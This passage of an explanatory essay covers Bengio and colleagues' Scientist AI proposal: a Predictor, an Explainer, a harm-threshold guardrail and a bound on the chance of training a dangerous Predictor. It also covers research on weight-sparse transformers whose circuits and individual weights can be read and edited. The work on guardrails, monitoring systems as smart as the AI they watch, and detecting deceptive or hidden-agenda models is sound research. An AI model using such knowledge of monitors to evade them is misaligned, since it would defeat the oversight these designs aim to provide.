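1. Software converts documents into records. Most become claims with a source, such as "this author wrote that the drug works". Only measurements, proofs and similar results count as direct facts.
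2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability of any statement given others. Training aims for the Bayesian posterior and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.
3. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for the records. For a claim that the drug works, these must include "the drug works".
4. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by too much.

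For example, if the probability of the harm is 0.1% when the system stays silent and 1% when it answers, the log-odds rise by 2.3. A limit of 2 would block the answer.

This design partly addresses Wentworth's argument. The word "rain" in his causal graph has no effect on what the software does, but Scientist AI's Predictor takes words as input, so replacing "rain" with a random string would change its answers. People could also ask about a new concept by writing a sentence instead of adding a node to a graph.

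But a network that uses a sentence may still give it the wrong meaning. Suppose the Predictor treats "the drug works" as "most experts would say that the drug works". The two readings predict the same documents wherever experts are right or nobody has made a direct measurement. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the intended reading because a single fact can explain many sources' claims, and because measurements and proofs give some direct evidence. They call this an assumption that experiments need to check. Telling the two readings apart is an identifiability problem, and a reasoning shortcut here would be hard to spot because the sentence would look right.

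People can read the Explainer's statements and the probabilities attached to them, and the safety argument does not require them to read the Predictor's weights. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalise explanations that did not support their conclusions. They acknowledge that the network might also encode beliefs that it can't express as statements. The problem of finding out what knowledge a network encodes when its answers may not reflect it is called eliciting latent knowledge, and they write that their design does not fully resolve it.

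Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would provide no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. They have not measured either number for a real system. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by Bengio's organisation LawZero, describes the chance of a dangerous result as extremely small,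 but this claim depends mostly on the conditions stated with it.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by the real world. If the data and the prior don't reflect a hazard, even a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will fail to predict it. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open, and they don't cover misuse or harm from honest mistakes.

In late 2026 the design was still mainly a written proposal. The July 2026 version specifies what the software that converts documents must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article dated November 2026, describes the system as still being built and puts LawZero's initial funding at 40 million dollars. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio wanted to demonstrate the method first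 and then seek the resources to train it on the scale of the leading AI systems. He said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the system it monitors. So even if a small demonstration showed that the statements are readable, they might not stay readable at the size the guardrail would need.

### Networks with few connections

Other researchers start with neural networks and try to make their calculations readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on computer code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

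They then chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. One circuit decides whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened the text.
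2. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, a later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections its main components have to the rest of the network, so changing one of these components could also affect other behaviour through the remaining 32.

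Gao and colleagues used their understanding of a circuit to predict mistakes. Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then compares the average with a threshold. The example below uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.30.

| Text | Opening brackets ÷ length | Brackets the circuit closes | Right answer |
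|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1/5 = 0.20 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2/5 = 0.40 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2/20 = 0.10 | One | Two |
| Simple list after a stray bracket | 2/6 = 0.33 | Two | One |

The researchers confirmed both kinds of mistake in the real network. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. These results are evidence against Worden's claim that nobody can make general predictions about a neural network, at least for a small network and a simple task.

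The circuit also shows why a readable fault may be hard to repair. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would fix the long nested list but break the short simple one. To handle both, the network would have to count brackets instead of averaging them, which means changing its structure.

### Changing what the circuits reveal

Gao and colleagues used a sparse network to change a dense one. For a dense network that was already trained, they trained a sparse network together with "bridges", which translate internal values between the two networks. They changed the value that records the type of quotation mark in the sparse network, then translated that change into the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change to whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. Both changes altered internal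 values for a particular input, not the weights, so they resemble concept corrections more than lasting edits.

A lasting edit requires knowing what individual weights do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can capture when a weight matters. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small programs, such as one that detects particular numbers. One weight mattered mainly near words about speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

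To score a description, they restored the deleted weight only where the description applied, then only where it did not. Suppose deleting the weight raises the network's prediction error by 0.010. Restoring it only where the description applies cuts the increase to 0.002, which removes 80% of the increase. Restoring it only everywhere else cuts the increase to 0.009, which removes 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it is 80%. A description passed if it scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half the text. The last column of the table counts only weights whose descriptions passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

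| Share of nonzero weights with a good description | On the original text | On one new sample | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of computer code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

This comes close to Wentworth's task of removing the labels and working out the meanings again. It succeeded for about one in seven nonzero weights in the best case and almost none in an ordinary language model. The drop from 12.0% to 0.4% for Pythia also shows how easily a plausible description can fit the text it was based on and fail on other text. The researchers sampled only one type of layer, and the models were small.

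Deleting a weight is a simple edit, so an editor can use a good description to predict where the deletion will have side effects, much as a GAM's curve shows which patients a change will affect. The editor can't use it to work out what the new predictions will be or how to give the weight a better value. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also didn't test whether anyone could use the descriptions to correct a mistake.

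Larger models will make both steps harder. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the leading systems. They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they worked out by hand. They suggest using bridges to study a few important kinds of behaviour, such as deception, in a large model, and accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.
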